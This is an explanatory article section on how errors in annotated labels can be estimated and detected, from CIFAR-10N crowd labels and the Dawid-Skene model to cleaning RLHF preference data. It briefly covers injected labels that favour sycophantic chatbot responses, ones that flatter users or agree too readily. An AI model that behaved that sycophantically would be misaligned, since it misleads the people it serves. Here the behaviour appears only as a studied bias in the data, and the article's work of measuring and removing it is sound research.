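### Human mistakes depend on content

There is good evidence that people's mistakes depend on content. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to label the 50,000 training photos of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each photo independently. About 18 per cent of the individual labels in the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, differ from the official ones.

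To test whether the risk of a mistake depended only on the class, Wei and colleagues divided the photos of each true class into five clusters of similar photos with k-means, an algorithm that splits items into a chosen number of groups. The mix of labels differed clearly between the five clusters of deer photos, whereas it would have been about the same if only the class mattered. The researchers also created artificial errors with the same average matrix but no dependence on content, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the human errors were likewise independent of content ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-36}$). They needed the official labels for this test, so an annotation team with only noisy labels could not repeat it on its own data.

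CIFAR-100N, the companion dataset, has one worker's label for each CIFAR-100 photo. For some classes, including pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one particular wrong class more often than the correct one. These are real cases of a wrong label in the majority, but not all of the dataset's errors are clear-cut. When a photo shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish" and workers tend to choose "man", which is at least defensible.

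Content-dependent errors also do more damage in training. When Wei and colleagues trained a standard classifier on a version of CIFAR-10N with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, it was 9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on artificial errors with the same matrix. They also found that networks memorised the human errors more easily, probably because people mislabel misleading images, which have a pattern that networks can learn.

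*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* cites psychological and physiological evidence that people tend to put things that look alike into the same class. Blurred or ambiguous images that look alike are therefore likely to get the same wrong label. Based on this, the paper assumes that the closer two items are, the more similar their transition matrices should be. This assumption is realistic and reduces the number of unknowns, but it also describes how a whole neighbourhood of items can end up with the same wrong label.

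### Assumptions that make error rates recoverable

Despite the non-identifiability argument, some methods can provably estimate error rates from noisy labels alone. They rely on assumptions that rule out all but one of the possible explanations for the observed labels.

Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that an item and its two nearest neighbours belong to the same true class. If so, their three labels are like three attempts at labelling the same item. The paper's High-Order-Consensus (HOC) estimator uses how often each combination of labels occurs to estimate the error rates. SimiFeat-R uses HOC to decide how many labels to flag in each class.

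With two classes, the idea fits in three equations. Let $p$ be the share of comments that are truly abusive, $a$ the probability that annotators label an abusive comment "abusive", and $b$ the probability that they label a harmless comment "abusive". If mistakes are independent within each class, the shares of single labels, pairs and triples that consist entirely of "abusive" labels are

$$m_1 = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad m_2 = pa^2 + (1-p)b^2, \qquad m_3 = pa^3 + (1-p)b^3$$

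There are three unknowns and three measurable quantities. To solve the equations, take the quadratic equation $z^2 - sz + q = 0$ whose roots are $a$ and $b$. Then $a^2 = sa - q$, and the same holds for $b$. Averaging over the two classes gives $m_2 = s m_1 - q$. Multiplying by $a$ or $b$ before averaging gives $m_3 = s m_2 - q m_1$. Hence

$$s = \frac{m_3 - m_1 m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2}, \qquad q = s m_1 - m_2$$

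Pairs alone would not be enough. Liu gives two solutions that predict the same frequencies, up to rounding, for single labels and pairs. In one, 70 per cent of the items are positive and the error rate is 20 per cent on both positive and negative items. In the other, 80 per cent are positive and the error rates are 24.2 per cent on positive items and 7 per cent on negative ones. Only the triples distinguish them, since all three labels are positive 36.1 per cent of the time in the first case and 34.8 per cent in the second.

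We can apply the equations to two cases using the 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are abusive. In both cases, annotators mislabel 2 per cent of the harmless comments. In the first, they also miss a random tenth of the abusive comments. In the second, they instead miss exactly the 100 sarcastic abusive comments, whose nearest neighbours are also sarcastic.

| | Random misses | All the sarcastic comments |
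|---|---|---|
| Single labels "abusive" | 10.80% | 10.80% |
| Pairs both "abusive" | 8.14% | 9.04% |
| Triples all "abusive" | 7.29% | 9.00% |
| Estimated share of abusive comments | 10% | 9% |
| Estimated share of these that annotators missed | 10% | 0% |
| True share that annotators missed | 10% | 10% |

The estimate is exactly right when the misses are random, but the same equations give an error rate of zero for abusive comments when the misses are systematic. The sarcastic comments and their neighbours are all labelled "harmless", so the estimator counts them as correctly labelled harmless comments.

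For $K$ classes, the method counts how often each of the $K + K^2 + K^3$ combinations of one, two and three labels occurs, and searches for the matrix that best fits these frequencies. Zhu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if neighbours share a true class, mistakes are independent given that class, the matrix is invertible, and the correct label is the most common one for every class. The assumption about neighbours often roughly holds. An image and its two nearest neighbours belonged to the same class in 99.99 per cent of cases when the encoder was trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, and in 78 to 89 per cent when 20 or 40 per cent of the training labels were wrong.

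Zhu and colleagues also estimate separate matrices for different regions of the embedding. On CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent content-dependent errors, a classifier that used 300 local matrices was 77.4 per cent accurate, compared with 70.7 per cent for one that used a single global matrix. Local estimates can therefore help when error rates vary. But in a region where annotators always give the same wrong label, the labels in every triple agree, so even a local estimate detects no errors.

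Another way to recover the matrix is to use anchor points, which are items that certainly belong to a particular class, such as sharp close-ups of dogs. If annotators label 5 per cent of these photos "cat", the matrix entry for dogs labelled as cats is 5 per cent. To find anchor points without trusted labels, methods usually train a classifier on the noisy labels and pick the items it classifies most confidently. The resulting matrix is only right for other dogs if annotators mislabel them at the same rate. Worse, a sarcastic comment that annotators always label "harmless" would look like a perfect anchor point for that class.

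Finally, nearly every method relies on the assumption that correct labels are in the majority in some sense. The equations above produce two label rates, 0.9 and 0.02, but don't show which belongs to the abusive comments. Matching them requires assuming that annotators apply the label "abusive" more often to abusive comments than to harmless ones. The 2026 estimator in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* still requires each label to be more common in its own class than in any other.

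The error on sarcastic comments breaks some of these assumptions and leaves others intact:

| Assumption | What it is for | In the case of the sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours share a true class | using their labels as repeated labels of one item | holds |
| Mistakes are independent, given the true class | calculating the frequency of pairs and triples | fails, because neighbouring sarcastic comments all have wrong labels |
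| Each class has anchor points | reading the error rates off clear cases | holds for open insults |
| One matrix applies to all items | extending those rates to other items | fails |
| The correct label is in the majority | deciding which class is which | holds for abusive comments overall (90% correct), fails for sarcastic ones (0%) |

Anyone who checked the majority assumption on a random sample of abusive comments would therefore find it satisfied.

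Researchers have proposed further assumptions for content-dependent errors. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists a limit on the error rate, error rates that depend on the parts of an item, and extra information about the matrix. It then models the causal relations among items, classes and labels. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each item into a part that determines the true class and a part that contributes to mistakes. It proves that the matrix is identifiable if a method can recover the second part. For the sarcastic comments, recovering that part would mean knowing that the ironic tone misleads annotators and does not make the comment harmless, but the two worlds differ on this point.

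More surprisingly, Liu proves that one noisy label per item can be enough if the items have suitable features. The features must be independent of one another within each true class, and each must help distinguish the classes. They then serve as extra annotators. With $K$ classes, $K$ such features are enough if the items fall into known groups, each with its own matrix. With $G$ unknown groups, $2GK - 1$ features are enough, or seven for two classes and two groups. This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument. Moving the sarcastic comments from one true class to the other changes which features are independent within a class, so the independence assumption will normally hold in at most one of the worlds. The theorem gives the right answer if that world is the real one, but we can't tell from the labels whether it is.

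### Asking several annotators

An obvious remedy is to ask more than one person. If three annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, then with two classes the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Voting also reduced errors in CIFAR-10N. Individual workers mislabelled between 17.2 and 18.1 per cent of the photos, while the majority label was wrong for 9.0 per cent. If every photo had been equally likely to be mislabelled and the workers had erred independently, at most 8.3 per cent of the majority labels would have been wrong, and 44 per cent of the photos would have had at least one wrong label. In fact, 40 per cent did. Mistakes therefore fell on the same photos more often than they would have by chance, partly because some classes are harder than others.

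All three workers agreed on 60.27 per cent of the photos, and all three matched the official label on 59.79 per cent. They therefore unanimously chose a different class from the official one on 0.48 per cent, or about 240 photos. The workers' labels alone do not distinguish these photos from the other 30,000 unanimous ones. Comparison with the official labels identifies them, although in some of the 240 cases the workers may be right and the official label wrong.

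In theory, repeated labels can do more than correct isolated mistakes. Liu proves that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify an item's own matrix $T(x)$, up to a swap of the classes, if the labels are "informative" and independent given the true class. Nguyen and colleagues say that an item needs at least $2C-1$ labels for $C$ classes, which is three for two classes but 19 for ten. They criticise Liu's result for relying on a condition that is hard to check in practice. The two results are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues allow any matrix, while Liu's requirement that labels be informative excludes the difficult ones.

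A matrix is informative in this sense if no row is a combination of the others, so that each true class leads to a different pattern of labels. Suppose annotators label sarcastic comments "harmless" whether they are truly harmless or abusive. The rows for the two classes are then identical, so the labels contain no information about the true class, no matter how many are collected.

Collecting $2C-1$ labels per item is also expensive. A dataset with 1,000 classes would need 1,998 additional labels for each item. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by generating the additional labels from those of the item's nearest neighbours, which is reasonable for scattered mistakes. But if the neighbours all have the same wrong label, the generated labels will be wrong too.

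### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, even if one is careful and another guesses. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimates each annotator's reliability without needing trusted labels. It assumes that each item has one true class and that annotators make mistakes independently of one another given that class. It also gives each annotator $j$ a matrix $Q^{(j)}$, whose entry $Q^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that the annotator gives the label $l$ to an item of true class $k$.

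The difficulty is circular, because estimating reliability requires the true classes, and estimating the true classes requires the reliabilities. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation, or EM, solves this by alternating between the two. Platanios, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Imperfect Annotations*, describe it for a more general model. For the basic one, it works as follows:

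1. For each item, start with the share of annotators who chose each class. If two of three say "abusive", the probability of "abusive" is 0.67.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional true labels and calculate each annotator's matrix from them, along with the share $\pi_k$ of each class in the dataset.
3. Recalculate the class probabilities of each item from the matrices. The probability that item $i$, with the labels $y_{ij}$, belongs to class $k$ is proportional to

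$$\pi_k \prod_j Q^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose abusive and harmless comments are equally common. Ann and Ben are each right 60 per cent of the time, and Cara is right 95 per cent of the time. Ann and Ben label a comment "abusive", and Cara labels it "harmless". The model multiplies the probabilities of the three labels, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 if the comment is abusive and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 if it is harmless. The probability that the comment is abusive is therefore 0.018/0.170, or about 11 per cent, so the model rates Cara's label as more probable than the majority's. In the next round, this comment slightly raises her estimated reliability and lowers that of the other two.

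The algorithm never compares annotators with the truth, so it measures their reliability by how much they agree with each other, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. Platanios and colleagues point out that the model fits the data equally well if every true label and every annotator's accuracy are reversed. Starting from the majority vote steers the algorithm towards the solution in which most annotators are usually right, so it still relies on the majority assumption.

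A shared misconception can make all the annotators look more accurate than they are. For example, three annotators might label 1,000 comments, half of them abusive. On 800 of the comments, each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three mislabel the other 200, calling 100 sarcastic insults "harmless" and 100 friendly exchanges of mock insults "abusive". Each annotator's true accuracy over the whole set is 64 per cent.

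In the simplest version of the model, all annotators have the same accuracy $\alpha$ on both classes, so the three are expected to disagree on a share $3\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of the comments. They disagree on 48 per cent of the 800 and on none of the 200, which is 38.4 per cent of all the comments. Solving for $\alpha$ gives an estimated accuracy of 85 per cent. Without the 200 comments, the estimate would be 80 per cent, so the misconception raises the estimated accuracy by 5 points even though it lowers the true accuracy by 16.

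When all three annotators agree on a label, the model calculates a 99.4 per cent chance that it is correct. They agree on 616 labels in this example, but about 206 of those, or a third, are wrong. A team that sent only the disagreements to an expert would never check these errors.

### Annotators who make the same mistakes

If two annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a model can account for this. Platanios and colleagues learn an embedding for each annotator from that person's labels, so annotators with similar labelling habits have similar embeddings. They also let the probability of a mistake depend on both the item and the annotator, so the model can treat someone as reliable on open insults but unreliable on sarcasm. They report accuracy up to 25 per cent higher than earlier methods for combining labels on five crowdsourced datasets,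 including bird photos and sentence pairs.

In theory, such models can handle only limited correlation. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) proves that a model for combining rough labelling rules is identifiable. The proof divides the labellers into three groups and applies Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem, which requires independence between the groups but not within them. Annotators who share a training course or a native language could therefore form one group, as long as there are two other groups whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A misconception common to all three groups violates the independence requirement.

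The 2021 result is also only "generic", meaning that it holds for all parameter values except a set that would have zero probability if the values were drawn at random. These exceptions can still occur in practice. For example, a matrix with two identical rows is an exception, and annotators who all misunderstand sarcasm can produce one.

Grouping annotators by their labels can expose an error that some of them make and others don't. Suppose ten people label every comment, and three of them recognise sarcastic insults as abuse while seven don't. Mistakes on open insults are occasional and come from different people each time, but on sarcastic insults the same three always disagree with the same seven. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, so independent mistakes would hardly ever separate the same three from the rest on a hundred comments. A clustering algorithm would easily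 find the two groups, and the comments that divide them would all be sarcastic.

This discovery is useful, but it doesn't show which group is right. A model that assumes most annotators are usually right may well accept the seven's labels, and it would then rate the only three people who understood the task as less reliable. It makes more sense to show the disputed comments to whoever wrote the instructions. That is only possible if the dataset records who gave each label, rather than just the majority labels.

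If all ten annotators overlook sarcasm, there are no groups of disagreeing annotators to find. The error may escape detection even if they occasionally notice the sarcasm. Suppose each annotator recognises a sarcastic insult 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the ten will label it "abusive" in 65 per cent of cases. If the same annotators are right 80 per cent of the time on ordinary comments, at least one of them will be wrong about an ordinary comment in 89 per cent of cases. The sarcastic comments therefore cause less disagreement than the rest and look easier to label. Collecting many more labels for a sarcastic comment would establish precisely that 10 per cent of them are "abusive", but a harmless comment would get the same percentage from annotators who are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

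## How well do they find wrong labels in preference data?

A preference pair gives a detector little to check. Each response may be several hundred words long, but the label is a single bit that records which one the annotator chose, not why or how close the decision was. The label also applies only to the comparison between the two responses. Two questions about toothache may be close together in an embedding, but an annotator preferring the first answer to one is no evidence that the first answer to the other is better. Most detectors for preference data therefore use reward models to find pairs in which the annotator chose the lower-scoring response.

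### Pairs with no clear answer

Many pairs have no clearly better response. Anthropic-HH, also called HH-RLHF, contains about 169,000 pairs in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot responses. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that the researchers who built the dataset agreed with the crowd workers only about 63 per cent of the time. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the existing labels on 56 per cent of pairs, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

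Suppose 60 per cent of careful readers would prefer response A and 40 per cent response B. If annotators label 100 such pairs, about 40 labels will favour B. A perfect reward model would score A about 0.41 points higher, so a detector that flags every label that disagrees with the model would flag all 40, although none is a mistake.

Some audits try to leave such pairs out. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) has a language model look for contradictory labels in Anthropic-HH, and tells it to ignore toss-ups and report a contradiction only if one of the choices is objectively wrong. But individual annotators are inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares scores that the same person gave to similar items in two other datasets, and reports that gaps of 15 points or more are common.

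A model's confidence also doesn't separate errors from close calls very well. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict preferences. On the Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback datasets, the probe's mistakes were concentrated on pairs of responses with similar lengths, where the choice is most subjective. Discarding its less confident predictions barely improved precision.

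### Three ways to score a label

The reward gap is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$\text{gap} = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$$

To calculate the reward gap without trusted labels, researchers train several reward models on the noisy pairs, each from a different random starting point, and average their gaps. They then flag a fixed share of the pairs, starting with the lowest gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −1.2 means that the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.23, so flagging low gaps is the preference-data version of flagging labels to which a classifier assigns low probability. Both methods can miss frequent errors, because the model can learn to reproduce them.

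Reward-model voting replaces these models with a committee of reward models that other people trained on other data. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The committee predicts the labels itself, so this method is not unsupervised.

Perplexity-based scores use an ordinary language model. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text, so it is low for text the model finds predictable. The instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, compares a response's perplexity with and without the prompt:

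$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

If a response has a perplexity of 12 on its own and 6 after the prompt, its IFD is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the prompt didn't help predict the response, which may mean that the response ignores the prompt. One variant removes pairs based on the difference between the two responses' scores. These methods count as unsupervised because the language model doesn't predict which response people prefer. For the same reason, they are only loosely connected to the error they are supposed to find. For example, a false answer can be as predictable from the prompt as a true one.

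Some wrong labels are obvious enough that almost any sensible scoring method should catch them. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that estimates the reliability of each label during training. One prompt in UltraFeedback required a single number from 1 to 14 to classify a topic. The preferred response gave the right number but then added a long series of unrelated problems, some with wrong answers. The method estimated a 3.7 per cent chance that this label was right.

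### PrefCleanBench

The broadest comparison is in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which presents PrefCleanBench and tests 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. People labelled Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and people and AI models together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about harmful requests. Some of the 13 methods use the same detector but differ in whether they remove a pair or flip it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

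For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li first trained a language model, Llama3-8B, to imitate the chosen responses. They then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the chosen responses without a separate reward model. A reward model that was not on the voting committee scored the trained model's answers to test prompts. GPT-4o also compared 200 of these answers with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

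The table gives the average reward for most of the methods. The scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

| Method | Judges labels with an outside model? | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, remove | no | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | no | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
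| IFD difference, remove | no | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| IFD difference, flip | no | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | no | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | yes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | yes | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | yes | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | yes | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
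| All six reward models, remove | yes | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models, flip | yes | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee voted against gave the highest reward on every dataset. Yeh and Li also replaced DPO with seven other training algorithms. Across all eight algorithms and four datasets, removing these pairs raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations.

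Removing pairs by reward gap helped much less. The gain on HelpSteer2 was tiny, and on UltraFeedback removal lowered the reward. These figures are favourable to the method, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the pairs and reported the best result. Across all four shares and all four datasets, removal by reward gap raised the average reward in only 6 of 16 cases. When they scored the reported versions with two other reward models, it did better than no cleaning only on Anthropic-HH.

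In GPT-4o's comparisons on UltraFeedback, the model trained after reward-gap removal won or tied 68 per cent of the time, although its average reward had fallen. But this measure counts ties as successes, so two equally good models would both score above 50 per cent.

Flipping flagged labels was usually worse than removing the pairs. Five detectors were tested both ways on the four datasets, and removal gave the higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping beat no cleaning in only three cases, one of them by 0.005 points. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that a majority of the committee had flagged. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them, and both responses were generic or made up. Flipping the label on such a pair doesn't help, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

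### What a better-trained model proves

Yeh and Li say that their benchmark can't measure recall or false alarms because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are correct. A higher reward means that the scorer rates the model trained on the remaining data more highly, but this doesn't show that the discarded labels were wrong.

Another of their methods ignores the labels. It counts the topics and tasks that a tagging model finds in each prompt and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags. This discards nearly all of Anthropic-HH's 160,800 training pairs, whether their labels are right or wrong. The reward still rose from 6.00 to 6.72, about twice the gain from the reward-gap method. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from training on fewer pairs.

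Some results are also hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that a majority of the six reward models voted against raised the reward from 6.32 to 8.48, but removing only the pairs that all six voted against cut it to 3.27. The unanimous pairs are a subset of the majority pairs and should contain the more certain errors.

Yeh and Li attribute the committee's lead over GPT-4o partly to pairs in which both responses are harmful. A single judge has to pick one response, so it keeps about half of these pairs, and they expect the committee's mixed votes to remove more. But if six undecided models voted at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34 per cent of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The committee may instead be better at judging responses. It may also share some preferences with the scorer,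 since its members and the scorer are all reward models. In that case, removing labels that conflict with those preferences would raise the score even where the labels were right.

The unsupervised method also took longer. On Anthropic-HH, training and applying eight models for the reward gap took up to 16 hours on four large graphics processors, while the committee took less than 6 hours.

### Flipping labels without human checks

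A more direct test of the reward gap compares the corrected labels with human ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *RLTHF*. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for pairs from Anthropic-HH and from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, then ranked the pairs by reward gap. Agreement with human labels fell steadily towards the bottom of the ranking, so the gap does help identify wrong labels.

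Their method flips the labels with the most negative gaps automatically and asks people to label some of the pairs just above them. It trains the next reward model on those human labels together with pairs that have large positive gaps, and then repeats the process. To find out whether people were needed, Xu and colleagues also ran it without any human labels. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with human preferences on test pairs:

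| Round | Anthropic-HH, no human labels | Anthropic-HH, with human labels | TL;DR, no human labels | TL;DR, with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 79.9% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 84.7% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 87.7% | 75.2% | 83.7% |

Five rounds without human labels gained less than one percentage point on either dataset, even though about a quarter of the starting model's preferences were wrong. The reward model had probably learned GPT-4o's consistent mistakes along with its correct judgements.

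As a test of reward-gap flagging, the result is limited because it covers the whole loop of flipping, selecting and retraining, and doesn't show how many individual flips were right. The labels being checked also all came from one model, whose errors are probably more systematic than those of a large group of crowd workers, so the reward gap may do better on scattered human mistakes. How to choose the pairs that people check is a separate question, but the gain clearly came from the labels they provided.

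### Influence functions and injected bias

Measuring detection requires knowing which labels are wrong, so Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) added systematic errors to Anthropic-HH in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They used two samples of 15,000 pairs. In one, they took a fifth of the pairs and made the longer response the preferred one wherever it wasn't already, which changed 6.56 per cent of all the labels. In the other, they changed 4.17 per cent of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that flattered the user or agreed too readily. The language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had rated each response for sycophancy.

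Their detector extends the influence functions that Jain and colleagues used on names. It estimates how each training label changes the reward model's loss on a validation set of pairs whose labels are assumed to be good. For length bias, this set had 2,629 pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter response. If a training label favours a rambling answer over a short, correct one, learning from it pushes the reward model towards length and worsens its predictions on the validation pairs. The label therefore gets a positive influence score, which makes it suspicious. For sycophancy, the validation set had 171 pairs in which the preferred response was the less sycophantic one.

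The expensive part is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, $H^{-1}$. Min and colleagues approximate it from the gradients $v_i$ of the $n$ training pairs:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_i v_i^{\top}}{\lambda + v_i^{\top}v_i}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. With this formula, calculating an influence score requires only dot products between gradients. Each gradient has 42 million numbers, so the researchers shuffle them, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, divide them into about 65,000 bins, and add up the numbers in each bin. This roughly preserves the dot products and shrinks a gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and calculating the influence scores then took about a minute and a half.

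They compared this with four simpler scores. Self-confidence is the probability the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and entropy measures how undecided the model is. The other two measure how far a training pair's activations are from those of the validation pairs. One uses the distance to a near neighbour, and the other the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average, adjusted for how the activations vary together.

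| Score | Uses the validation set? | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | yes | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Self-confidence | no | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | no | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Neighbour distance | yes | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
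| Random ranking | no | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

The self-confidence row is the most informative about unsupervised detection. With two responses, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is $\sigma(\text{gap})$, so ranking by self-confidence is the same as ranking by a single model's reward gap. This ranking was only a little better than a random one at finding systematic errors whose location was known. An ensemble, or predictions on held-out pairs, might have improved it, since this reward model had trained for four epochs on the same labels it was ranking. Entropy did even worse because it ignores the annotator's label.

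Neighbour distance measures how close a pair is to the validation pairs. Unlike the neighbour vote that worked on images, it never compares training labels with each other, so its low score is weak evidence about how well a vote would work on preference data.

Influence functions did much better, but with their average precision, a reviewer would still have a lot of work. To find 80 per cent of the 984 injected length errors, the reviewer would have to read about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and roughly one in seven of those would be an injected error. With the self-confidence method, the reviewer would have to read about 9,700. These figures may be too pessimistic for every method, because they were calculated as if all the original labels were correct, and many probably weren't.

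### The validation set decides what counts as bias

The advantage of influence functions comes from the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced validation pairs whose preferred response was shorter with pairs whose preferred response was longer, the AUC for detecting length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly what reversing the first ranking would give. The method finds labels that conflict with the validation set, so someone has to know beforehand which way the annotators are biased.

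With that knowledge, one could use a much simpler rule and flag every pair whose preferred response is longer. This would catch all the injected length errors, since they all favour the longer response, but it would also flag most of the correct labels. Based on the study's figures for how often annotators prefer the longer response, the rule's AUC would be between 0.64 and 0.70, which is better than any of the four simpler scores in the table but worse than influence.

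The set can be small, since performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. But the set has to resemble the training data. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, which has newer responses and more varied prompts, the AUC for length was only 0.620.

Correcting the flagged labels can also go too far. Min and colleagues flipped the 9.84 per cent of labels with the highest influence, one and a half times the number they had corrupted, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was better rose from 50 to 64 per cent, above the 59 per cent with the original labels. They suggest that the flips also removed bias already in the dataset. But accuracy on pairs where the longer response was better fell from 45 to 38 per cent, below the 42 per cent with the original labels, so at least part of the change was probably a new bias towards short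 answers.

They also searched the original dataset, without injected errors. Four people, including two of the study's authors, chose the more helpful response in each pair without seeing the existing label, and could declare a tie.

| Pairs checked | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, same sample | 13 | 69 | 18 |
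| 100 most suspicious for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, same sample | 33 | 59 | 8 |

For length, the top of the list had 3.6 times as many wrong labels as a random selection, which is the best evidence that the method finds real errors as well as artificial ones. For sycophancy, the ratio was only 1.7. A third of the random labels in that sample were judged wrong, which shows how uncertain the standard is. A label counts as "wrong" here if another reader chose differently, and some of those choices will have been close.

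### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

One possible check is to ask annotators to confirm their own choices. Wu tested how well people notice when their choice has been recorded wrongly. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic-HH and picked the better response in each. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it.

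Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent). In 42 cases, they justified the response they had rejected by citing details found only in that response. In another 69, their justification matched their original choice, so they remembered something of it even though they didn't object. Most of the other justifications were too vague to match to either response.

The experiment suggests that annotators would miss most errors in the recording of their choices, and that many of those choices were weakly held. It doesn't show that 91 per cent of preference labels are unreliable, because the participants made their original choices before the swap. The experiment also made the swap hard to notice, since the page showed only one response and didn't show whether it had been on the left or the right.

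### Training on swapped labels

Wu also randomly swapped between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels in Anthropic-HH and trained two reward models of different sizes on them. Swapping 10 per cent lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30 per cent lowered it by 4.5, so a team that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice. Yet with 10 per cent swapped, the model already ranked 11 per cent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. The average score difference between chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive than accuracy. It halved when 16 per cent of the labels were swapped in the smaller model's training data, and when 33 per cent were swapped in the larger model's.

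As the labels became noisier, the smaller model relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped. Wu also reports a rise to 0.39 at 50 per cent, but that figure is a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation at 50 per cent was 0.15, partly because the scores had shrunk towards zero. Even at 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information, the model ranked responses partly by length. A reward gap from such a model would tend to flag labels that favour the shorter response, whether or not those labels are wrong.

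It also mattered where the errors were. Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. This is a problem for detection, because a wrong label is hardest to tell from a defensible one when the pair is close. It also shows that the labels on close pairs aren't random, since swapping random labels would have made no difference.

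A reward model's own scores may not reveal that it was trained on bad labels. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the training labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

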